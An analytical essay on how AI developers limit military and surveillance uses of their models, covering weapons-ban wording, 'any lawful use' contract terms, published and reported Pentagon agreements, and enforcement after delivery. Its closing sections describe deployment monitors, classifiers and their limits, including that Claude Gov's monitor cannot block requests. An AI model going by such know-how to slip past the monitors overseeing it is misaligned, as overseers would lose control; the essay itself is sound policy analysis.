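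The remaining wording forbids using the model to "select and engage targets without human approval". Now nobody has to decide what "develop" or "direct" means. The use is allowed if the drones send back a picture of each launcher and the commander approves each strike, but not if the drones find and destroy the launchers on their own. For this to work, the restriction has to cover the whole swarm. The voice model doesn't select targets, so a contractor could otherwise argue that its use of the model is harmless. To prevent this, the drafter has to forbid using the model "in any system that selects and engages targets without human approval".

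| Wording | The commander approves each strike | The drones choose targets and fire on their own |
|---|---|---|
| "Develop weapons" | Unclear for the contractor, probably allowed for the commander | The same |
| "Direct autonomous weapons" | Probably allowed | Forbidden if the model fills in the details of the order, unclear if it only passes the order on |
| "Select and engage targets without human approval" | Allowed | Forbidden if the restriction covers the whole system |

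"Approval" still needs a definition. The commander ordered the drones to destroy "any rocket launchers", and an aggressive lawyer could argue that this approved every launcher on the ridge. The drafter can rule out that reading by requiring a person to approve each target after the system has found it.

The wording about selecting and engaging targets is the clearest to apply here, but it permits a great deal, including voice control of any armed swarm whose operator approves the strikes. A developer that wants no involvement in weapons needs a broader ban, which can be just as precise. Anthropic's current public policy forbids customers to develop or operate "software or components" for operating weapons, including for targeting. That covers the voice model regardless of who approves the strikes. The April 2026 version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), instead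 forbade designing or developing "weaponization and delivery processes", and it is unclear whether those include voice control.

### What "domestic surveillance" meant in 2025

Anthropic had quarreled with the government over an undefined term before its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that two senior officials complained in September 2025 that the company had turned down contractors for federal law enforcement agencies who wanted an exception to its usage policy for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude, but it didn't define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement setting.

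The officials suspected Anthropic of using vague language so that it could enforce its rules selectively, for political reasons. They gave no example of Anthropic refusing one agency something it had allowed another, and Anthropic declined to comment. One official also objected that the company was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement does its job, which suggests that this official understood the ban and disliked it. A clearer definition would have helped the contractors but wouldn't have satisfied this official.

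But a contractor that guessed wrong about the policy couldn't always switch to another supplier, because in some cases, according to the officials, Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. The agencies used Claude for other national security work, such as cybersecurity, according to a source quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*.

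OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Albergotti took this to mean that police could use the model for legal monitoring. An agency can apply such a rule easily, since it already has to know whether its monitoring is authorized. But the rule prohibits little that the law doesn't already prohibit. Anthropic's wording prohibited more, but its limits were less clear.

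Anthropic had just tried to make its wording clearer. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), published that August, acknowledged that the old law enforcement section's exceptions for back-office tools and analytical software "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted". Each exception had presumably helped somebody, but together they made the section hard to follow. The company simplified the text and said that this didn't change what was allowed. The new version took effect on September 15, two days before Albergotti's article appeared, and still didn't define "surveillance".

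The version that took effect in November 2026 is more detailed. Its ban on tracking people without their consent includes "analysis of previously collected data", so a customer under the public policy could not run the officer's search. The officer might reply that the policy permits "anonymized analysis" and that the broker's file contains phone numbers but no names. The drafters seem to have expected this argument, because the permission doesn't apply if the analysis serves a forbidden purpose, and a list of phones seen at a consulate is useful mainly for finding their owners.

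### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over how much to settle in advance. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the best-known analysis, by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes the two by when somebody works out what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and officials have to study the road before anyone drives on it. A law that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a judge has to work out what was reasonable after a driver has been stopped or has crashed.

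Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply. If the same situation comes up thousands of times, studying it once and writing a rule takes less work than judging each case. If it may never come up, that work could be wasted. Kaplow also considered the people who have to obey. A driver can read a speed limit, while someone facing a standard has to guess or pay a lawyer, and some will guess wrong.

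The philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a good rule sometimes produces a bad result. A restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy diners. The ban also keeps out a quiet guide dog, and it does nothing about a customer with a shrieking parrot. The owner can add an exception for guide dogs once someone has thought of them. But if the waiter may ignore the ban whenever a dog seems well behaved, the waiter is judging each dog individually and the restaurant no longer has a rule. Schauer accepted that having rules means getting some wrong results. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons produced a wrong result of this kind when the Pentagon raised missile defense.

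A rule can be more precise than the ban on dogs. Kaplow pointed out that a rule can be as complicated as its drafters make it, so critics shouldn't compare a simple rule with a subtle standard and attribute the simple rule's faults to rules in general. Drafters can add definitions and exceptions, but each one adds to the time it takes to write and read the rule.

Case-by-case approval resembles a standard, because someone works out the answer only when the case arises. It can be worse than a standard for an officer, who has to wait for permission, whereas a driver who isn't sure what speed is reasonable can still drive and take the risk. Judges also publish their decisions, and after enough of them a standard becomes nearly as predictable as a rule. A developer's answers to secret requests can't give the next customer that predictability.

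### How many requests justify a rule

A written rule can take less total time than case-by-case review if there are enough requests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rule takes 400 hours to write and 1 hour to apply to each request, while a review procedure takes 40 hours to set up and 10 hours per request. After n requests, the rule has taken 400 + n hours and the reviews have taken 40 + 10n. Both reach 440 hours at 40 requests, and after that the rule takes less time.

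This assumes that the rule's answers are as good as the reviewers'. If the rule instead leads to extra mistakes that add an average of 2 hours per request, each request takes 3 hours, and the rule saves time overall from the 52nd request. In general, if the extra mistakes add e hours per request, the break-even point is 360 / (9 − e) requests. When e is 8, that is 360 requests. When e is 9 or more, the rule never breaks even, and when e is 10, each request under the rule takes an hour longer than case-by-case approval.

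An average of 2 hours can describe very different situations. One request in 50 might lead to 100 hours of argument and rework, or one in 5,000 might cause a disaster that takes 10,000 hours to clean up. Most organizations would prefer the more frequent arguments, and if the disaster kills people, it makes little sense to measure it in hours. But reviewers make mistakes too, and a tired reviewer on the thirtieth request of the week may do worse than a well-written rule. In that case e is negative and the rule starts saving time after even fewer requests.

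For a customer as big as the Pentagon, the number of requests matters most. At 3,000 requests a year, one for every thousand people in the Department, reviewing would take 30,040 hours in the first year, or about 15 full-time staff. The rule would take 3,400 hours, or 9,400 including the 2-hour mistakes. For an unusual request that comes up three times in a decade, reviewing would take 70 hours and the rule 403. A sensible developer would write rules for common requests and have reviewers handle the unusual ones.

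Missile defense is an exception to this calculation. Interceptions are rare, which favors case-by-case review, but 90 seconds is too little time for one. When an answer has to be immediate, the drafters should write the rule in advance, even if they expect to use it only once.

The calculation also leaves out who bears each burden. The developer spends the 400 hours, while the customer bears most of the delay under a review procedure. If the rule wrongly permits a search, the people whose phones are in the file are harmed, and they have no say in choosing between a rule and a review. A developer that counted only its own hours would write too few definitions.

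### Twenty years of exceptions

Emil Michael's complaint that he couldn't foresee 20 years of exceptions is a large-scale example of the problem Schauer describes. Each exception covers a case somebody has thought of, and a war will produce other cases.

The objection is strong against a long list of bans. If a contract contains 25 pages of prohibitions, many new uses will fall under one of them, and the military will have to ask for an exception each time. A contract that forbids two things and permits the rest already allows most unforeseen uses, so the military needs exceptions only for those that fall under the two bans. Anthropic's move from the long list to the short one therefore answers much of Michael's complaint.

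Narrow drafting would reduce the remaining problem. A ban on weapons that select and attack people without human approval wouldn't cover a laser that shoots down drones or a system that intercepts missiles, so neither would need an exception. The drafters could also write exceptions for whole categories, such as defense against incoming weapons, instead of listing individual missiles. For unforeseen emergencies, the contract could let a commander depart from a restriction to stop an attack in progress and tell the developer within 72 hours. The military could interpret "an attack in progress" too broadly, but the commander wouldn't need to call anyone before acting.

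A contract doesn't have to cover 20 years. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was for two years, so its drafters only had to consider uses likely to come up by mid-2027. Developers already revise their public policies often. Anthropic's has had five versions since September 2023, according to Rijo. The company now describes the revisions as annual, although two versions took effect within three weeks of each other in June 2024. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) said the latest revision drew on misuse in weapons development and surveillance that the company had observed over the previous year, and it gave customers five weeks' notice.

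Revising the rules also takes time, but probably not much. In the invented example, if an annual revision takes 50 hours and saves one hour per request by preventing mistakes, it saves more time than it takes in any year with more than 50 requests.

A military contract would be harder to revise well. Anthropic learned about the misuse by watching its commercial customers, but it can't see what the Department asks Claude. It would have to rely on the Department to report which restrictions hindered its work, and the Department would have little reason to report uses that ought to be forbidden, so revisions would probably loosen the terms over time.

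Frequent revision also makes a restriction less predictable, and predictability was the main reason to write it down. Shoker calls company policies on military use volatile, and a weapons designer has as much reason to worry about that as a civil liberties group. A missile shield may be in service for decades, and its engineers won't build it around a model whose terms could become stricter every year.

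The contract can deal with most of this. It can keep the restrictions unchanged until renewal unless both sides agree to a change, and it can let the military keep using a model in any system that complied with the terms when the system was built. Anthropic would give up little by promising this, because it couldn't alter or shut off a model after delivery. The military would still have to negotiate over each new model, as it does over the price.

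Michael and Amodei traded draft contract language by email for three months. On March 4, 2026, after reading Anthropic's latest draft, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close", according to the U.S. District Court. This suggests that it is possible to write acceptable restrictions for the military, though it doesn't prove that the two sides would have signed.

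## Any lawful use: leaving the decision to government lawyers

Under an "any lawful use" term, the officer with the location data only has to ask her agency's lawyers, and nobody at the developer has to define "mass" surveillance or take a call during a missile attack. In January 2026, the Department of War decided to demand this term in all its AI contracts. Two months later, the agency that negotiates many contracts for the civilian government proposed a similar term.

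### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026) made the demand in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo that Hegseth issued on January 9. Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Two sentences near the end cover usage policies. They require the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and give the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract for AI services.

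Hegseth didn't define "lawful" or say who decides what is. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school who studies government procurement, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that his wording covers technical limits as well as contractual ones. That seems right, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request isn't free from its developer's constraints, even if the contract allows the request.

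"Lawful" also doesn't cover many of the Department's own rules. A secretary can't waive a statute unless Congress allows it, but most of the Department's rules about AI are policies, which the secretary or his deputies can change. The memo created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and assigned Emil Michael to set it up. Hegseth also ordered the Department's AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with the memo. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" because it trusts the Department's current policies is relying on rules that the board can waive.

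### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that civilian agencies use to buy software and services. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause released in March, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing work based on the developer's "discretionary policies". However, the developer would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would apparently have had to switch off an added filter but could have kept a refusal that came from training. This distinction is odd because either one would stop a government user from completing the same task.

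GSA narrowed the license after the draft drew heavy criticism from industry. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order. An agency that bought a model to answer taxpayers' letters could no longer cite a general license to use the same model to track people.

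After a second round of comments, GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it will remain policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which the agency has set no dates.

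The final GSA clause still takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The effect depends on the scope of the license. A developer's ban on surveillance conflicts with a license for any lawful purpose, but it may not conflict with a license that covers only answering letters.

The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and feared officials could use it to exclude a vendor. A year earlier, officials had made nearly the same complaint about Anthropic's undefined ban on "domestic surveillance".

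### Who reviews a proposed use

Lawyers never see most military uses of a language model, such as summarizing a supply report, because those uses need no legal opinion. They review a use when it involves force, weapons or information about Americans.

A commander planning an air strike has a military lawyer, called a judge advocate, on her staff. The lawyer checks that the target is military, that the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military gain, and that the plan fits the rules of engagement. The lawyer then advises the commander, who makes the decision. If a language model helped find the target, the lawyer will mostly want to know how often the model is wrong and who checked its work.

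Harder questions go to the general counsel of the military department or of the Department of War, a civilian appointed by the president. One opinion from that office can settle thousands of later cases. The government therefore faces the same choice as the developer between writing a rule and judging each case, and the developer can't see how the government makes that choice.

Lawyers separately review new weapons to determine whether the law of war permits them. Autonomous weapons must also comply with Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Department policy last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate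 level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The official in Michael's post is one of the three who approve development. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including defenses that protect a base with people on it from a sudden or overwhelming attack, if an operator supervises them and can stop them. Michael's case of the laser and the sleeping soldiers fits this exemption almost exactly. The Pentagon had exempted a whole category of defensive weapons years before he raised the case with Anthropic.

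The directive may change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued in June 2026, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, requires intelligence agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they handle information about U.S. persons. The Defense Department's 2016 manual of these procedures covers what an agency may collect, how long it may keep the information and how its staff may search it. Inspectors general and oversight officers check compliance, and employees must report activities that may have broken the rules.

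### The purchased location data under review

Suppose the officer's agency belongs to the Department, and its lawyers review her request to list the phones that were at a foreign consulate last month.

The officer's lawyers would probably begin with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. But the officer's agency bought its file from a broker that sold it voluntarily. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. The ruling didn't address purchases, so the officer's lawyers can defend the same view.

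The lawyers would next check whether the agency may hold the data. The 2016 manual treats information as publicly available if the public can get it by subscription or purchase. The agency also needs an authorized mission, and watching for foreign spies is one. The file covers two million phones, many of them Americans'. The manual calls for higher-level approval when the volume or sensitivity of information about U.S. persons raises special concerns, so a senior official would probably have to sign off.

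The officer should also tailor the search itself to her mission and avoid pulling up more about Americans than she needs. A list of visitors to one building during one month is fairly narrow. The lawyers might require her to write down her reasons, or to leave the 300 Americans on the list unidentified until she has grounds to suspect one of them. With conditions like these, the lawyers would probably approve the search.

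Some agencies have gone further. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it kept American location data in a separate database, that analysts needed special permission to search it, and that it had granted permission five times in two and a half years. This safeguard is stricter than many developers would have thought to write, but the agency set it and can relax it.

A colleague might instead want a model to follow all two million phones for a year and work out where each owner sleeps, works and worships. The same lawyers would want a much stronger reason, and good ones would probably refuse. But they would be relying mostly on the manual and their own judgment of what is proportionate, since no statute plainly forbids the government from analyzing data it has bought. If another lawyer reads the manual more permissively, the search is a lawful use, and a developer that has accepted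 the "any lawful use" term has no contractual objection to it.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its deal for classified systems hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. It published several paragraphs of the contract but not the whole text. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The paragraphs that follow set limits on weapons, surveillance and law enforcement, and nearly all of these limits refer to rules that already bind the government.

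Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids only what another rule already forbids. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which isn't the same as human control. If no other law or policy requires human control over a given weapon, the clause doesn't stop the Department from letting the model direct it. OpenAI said it was confident this could not happen, partly because the model runs only in the cloud behind OpenAI's own technical safeguards.

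The original surveillance clause has the same structure. It requires the Department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives, and it bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The officer's search has a foreign intelligence purpose and several constraints, so the clause would allow it for the same reasons that the government's lawyers had already approved it.

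OpenAI responded to the worry about changing rules by saying that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". If the Department loosened its policy on autonomous weapons next year, its use of OpenAI's models would still have to meet the old standard. This would be valuable, but in the language OpenAI published, only Directive 3000.09 has an exact date. The statutes appear under the names they got in 1947 and 1978, and Congress has amended both many times since. Tillipman points out that the public can't judge how the freeze works without the full agreement. Even a perfect freeze would preserve only the text, and lawyers could still disagree about what it means. They still argue about how the Fourth Amendment applies to phones, though its wording hasn't changed since 1791.

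After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. It adds that the Department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including with purchased personal information. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

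The amendment is a clear improvement on the February text. Amodei had complained that the government could lawfully buy Americans' records, and the Department accepted a limit that explicitly covers purchased records. If the officer picked a dozen Americans from her list and asked the model to follow their phones for a month, she would be tracking them deliberately, which the contract would appear to forbid even if her agency's manual did not.

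It is less clear whether the ban covers the officer's original search for spies. Tillipman observes that "intentionally" could limit the ban to cases in which somebody sets out to monitor Americans, excluding information about them that is a by-product of another task, such as that search. Tillipman thinks the word might defeat the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or requires special handling for them. The officer could foresee that her search would turup information about Americans, because Americans visit consulates.

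Tillipman is also concerned about who interprets the agreement. The March sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which might reinforce the ban or might restrict it to surveillance that is already illegal. She concludes from the structure of the agreement that the Department interprets the phrase, whereas Anthropic had reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. The sentence about deliberate tracking helps OpenAI somewhat, because the Department would have to argue against an understanding it had put in writing. But in an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards, and a dispute can take months or years. OpenAI hasn't said whether this is an ordinary contract or an "other transaction" agreement, a more flexible kind in which the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiated.

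The exclusion of intelligence agencies may not cover everyone who does intelligence work. An intelligence officer in an Army brigade might still be able to use the model, because a brigade isn't obviously an "intelligence agency".

### What Google and xAI agreed to

The public knows much less about the other two companies. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentioned in January that the Department planned to put xAI's Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he assumed xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". He was guessing about a competitor, so his remark is poor evidence of what xAI signed.

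The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to that report, under the agreement the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement also gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If the wording is "should not", it is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, since contract lawyers usually read "should" as a recommendation.

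| Agreement | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | All lawful purposes | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Not where law or policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, March amendment | Unchanged | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not", for mass domestic surveillance | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight |
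| xAI, as reported | All lawful uses | No known limit | No known limit |

Neither Google nor xAI has published its agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the reported phrases are complete, whether the contracts define "surveillance" or "oversight", whether they tie the Department to today's laws, or how the companies could object. xAI may have negotiated limits that nobody has reported, or it may have asked for none.

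### The case for this arrangement

Americans who dislike how their armed forces use AI can elect a president and members of Congress who will change the rules, but they can't vote out an AI company's chief executive, such as Dario Amodei. The White House based its policy on this idea. Its memorandum describes public trust in the military as resting on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process down to the troops, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. Altman accepted much of the argument. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told his staff, according to Tillipman.

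Government lawyers also know more about the cases. The Department employs thousands of lawyers, many with years of experience in the law of war or surveillance. They can read the secret file, question the officer and find out what happened the last time someone tried this. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts and had to ask Palantir about the Venezuela raid. The officer's lawyers could attach conditions to her search that a developer could not have included in a ban written years earlier for every customer.

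A single standard for all suppliers also has practical advantages. The January memo's goals are to give three million people access to leading models and to let engineers switch models quickly. If eight suppliers each had their own definition of surveillance, the officer might have to learn eight policies, and her search could become forbidden overnight because someone in another office had switched models. Under "any lawful use", she learns one set of rules, which still applies when the model changes. A single standard also keeps the developer with the strictest policy from losing business to the one with the loosest.

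The argument from elections is strong on who should command the armed forces, but weaker on whether every supplier must sell for every purpose. A company that declines to make part of a weapon hasn't overruled the voters, because the government can still make the part itself or buy it elsewhere. The argument is stronger if there is only one good supplier, as there was for a while on the classified networks, and it weakens with each new supplier the Pentagon approves.

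The Department hasn't achieved a single standard either. OpenAI's agreement excludes intelligence agencies and limits the use of purchased data, and neither restriction appears in reporters' descriptions of xAI's terms. If OpenAI is right that its contract freezes today's policies, the Department would have to apply the 2023 weapons directive to OpenAI's models even after replacing it for every other company's. The Pentagon evidently accepts some variation. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon issued contract templates in October 2026 for the administration's rules on "ideological neutrality", it let its components tailor the wording to the risks of each purchase.

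### Gaps in the law and secret interpretations

The worked example shows a gap in the law that Amodei had also complained about. Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes before anyone could buy location data on a whole city's residents and use an AI model to analyze all of it. A government lawyer who applies those statutes honestly may have to approve a search that most members of Congress would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The gap is wider for autonomous weapons, because the main American rule on them is a Department directive rather than a statute.

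The government says it doesn't want to exploit these gaps. OpenAI reported that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and wasn't planning any. The June memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". These assurances should comfort a developer that fears a rogue officer, but they do little for one that objects to something the law allows, because the memorandum's test is again whether the surveillance is lawful.

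Government lawyers have also interpreted laws in secret. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, accepted the government's argument that the phone records of nearly all Americans could count as relevant. Most people learned of the program in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the court's order. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorized the program.

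A developer selling an AI model for "any lawful use" in 2010 would have had no contractual reason to object to the model's use on those records. Judges had approved the program, and some members of Congress had been briefed on it. The government's legal review wasn't careless, but it reached a conclusion that another court rejected nine years later, once outsiders could argue against it. A developer's written ban on mass surveillance would at least have given someone else a reason to ask about the program, though the developer might never have found out that its model was involved.

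Some of the current rules on military AI are secret as well. The June memorandum provides for a classified annex, and the public can't know whether the annex affects how lawyers should read the published parts. The government can reasonably refuse to publish details of how it uses AI against its enemies, but it could publish many legal interpretations without revealing any operation. For example, it could say whether it thinks the manual permits a model to search purchased location data for a whole city.

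### The dismissal of the senior military lawyers

The arrangement depends on lawyers willing to refuse. In February 2025, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the services' top military lawyers. He said they weren't well suited to the job, and that he wanted lawyers who would give sound constitutional advice without acting as "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

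A secretary is entitled to advisers he trusts, and a lawyer who blocks lawful orders out of excessive caution does harm too. No public evidence shows that the dismissed lawyers had obstructed any use of AI, or that their successors have approved a use they shouldn't have. Federal law forbids Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that judge advocates give commanders.

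But that law doesn't stop a secretary from replacing the people who give the advice. Lower-ranking judge advocates who review doubtful requests will have noticed that senior lawyers lost their posts under a secretary who complained of roadblocks. The January memo reinforces this by directing the Department to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war" and to eliminate "blockers". Most judge advocates will probably go on giving honest advice, but the danger is in the close cases, which "any lawful use" leaves to them.

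### How far Pentagon projects follow the guidelines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's AI projects in a report published in October 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) summarizes GAO's finding that, according to officials, the weapons and other projects the Pentagon is building with AI don't always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons technology for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

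"Not always closely" could mean a missing form or an untested weapon, so the finding doesn't show that any project is dangerous. But it comes partly from officials, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and it weakens the argument that developers can rely on the Department's internal rules instead of their own. If officials approve a project under a guideline and the engineers then depart from it, a developer can no longer learn much from the approval about how the Department is using its model.

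Departing from a guideline usually isn't illegal, either. If the team building a target recognition system skips a recommended test that no statute requires, its use of the model may still be lawful, and a developer with a plain "any lawful use" contract couldn't claim a breach. OpenAI might be able to, because its contract also mentions "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text doesn't define those protocols, so OpenAI and the Department would first have to agree on whether they include the guidelines.

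## Enforcement: what a developer can see and stop after delivery

Suppose a developer's contract with a government agency forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but an employee there asks the model to track two million phones for a year anyway. The developer could train the model beforehand to refuse such requests, monitor the agency's use to detect them, make a claim under the contract, or withdraw the service.

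To win a contract claim, a developer needs proof that the agency broke a term, and an official or court with the power to grant a remedy. To monitor use, it needs access to the prompts, or at least to a program that reads them and reports back. Refusals trained into a model remain in place wherever it runs, including on networks the developer can't reach. But the model has only the prompt and the data it is given, so it can't verify whether a judge has approved a search. To withdraw the service, the developer needs control of the computers that run the model, or a customer willing to delete its copy.

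A developer that doesn't know about the search has no reason to make a claim or withdraw anything, so both measures depend on monitoring or a leak. Only a refusal works without anyone at the company noticing the search.

### Claude Gov after delivery

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, running safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had much less of this real-time protection. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or change the model's behavior.

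Anthropic also couldn't see the Department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery, so its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". It can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Department then test the replacement with prompts that resemble real work, and the Department controls when it goes into use. Anthropic answers questions during these tests but doesn't run or supervise them. Claude Gov might still refuse some requests because of its training, but Anthropic couldn't rely on that to enforce its policy.

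Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had told the appeals court it had no "kill switch". The company had a reason to present itself as powerless, since the government was accusing it in court of being able to sabotage military systems. Much of the technical evidence also came from Anthropic's own head of public sector work. But the government runs those systems and didn't contradict the evidence, which it could easily have done if the evidence was wrong.

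These facts remove most of Emil Michael's worry that Anthropic might switch off a model during an operation. They also mean the two restrictions Anthropic fought for depended almost entirely on the Department's willingness to follow them. Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

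Mission briefings are one other way for developers to learn about military uses. According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained, all four agreements from July 2025 allow the Department to brief the companies on its missions so that they can adapt their models to the work. A developer could learn a lot from these briefings, but the Department chooses what goes into them and is unlikely to include a search that breaks the contract.

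### OpenAI's cloud and filters

OpenAI designed its classified deployment to keep more control. In its account of the deal, OpenAI criticized other developers for weakening their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. That criticism fairly describes Claude Gov's live safeguards.

Under OpenAI's design, the model runs only in the cloud, and requests pass through a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates. The stack includes classifiers, which sort requests or answers by whether they appear to break a rule. OpenAI can update these classifiers while the model is in service. Engineers with security clearances help the Department use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check for itself that nobody is using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated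 decisions.

If the design works as described, the colleague's year-long search would have to pass a filter that OpenAI controls, and a cleared researcher might see it. That is much stronger enforcement than Anthropic had. However, OpenAI hasn't said how many prompts its cleared staff can read, or whether they may tell the company's leaders what they find. Under a contract amendment of February 27, 2026, OpenAI's engineers can work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer there could see much of how officers use the model. But her job is to make the system useful to the command, and secrecy rules may stop her from telling her managers about a questionable search.

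The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which might answer these questions, but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received from the Google and xAI deals. This doesn't show that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

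OpenAI also argues that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on the weapon itself. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep flying after the enemy jams its radio, but a weaker one for a weapon with a reliable connection, or for a system that picks targets in a data center and sends the list to the drones. It also doesn't apply to the open-source models OpenAI has released, which others can run on their own computers. The drone swarm trial that Shoker described reportedly used those models, so OpenAI's safety stack may have had no part in it.

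### When a filter blocks a lawful use

Suppose the officer's own search, the list of phones at the consulate, triggers OpenAI's filter. Her agency's lawyers have approved the search and the contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI also claims "full discretion" over the safety stack. Tillipman asks which provision controls, and the paragraphs OpenAI has published don't answer that question.

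At a meeting hours before the deal, Altman told his employees that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model perform a task it refused, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. He repeated this after the signing, in remarks quoted in Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. By contrast, Tillipman reads the January memo as ruling out technical limits as well as contractual ones.

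Both could be right. The filter will probably prevail at first, because it blocks the search before anyone can argue about the contract. Afterwards the Department can ask OpenAI to loosen the filter, and if OpenAI refuses, the officer can run her search on a competitor's model. Altman seemed to expect this kind of friction when he told staff he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI's ability to keep the filter in place therefore depends on its models staying ahead of its competitors'.

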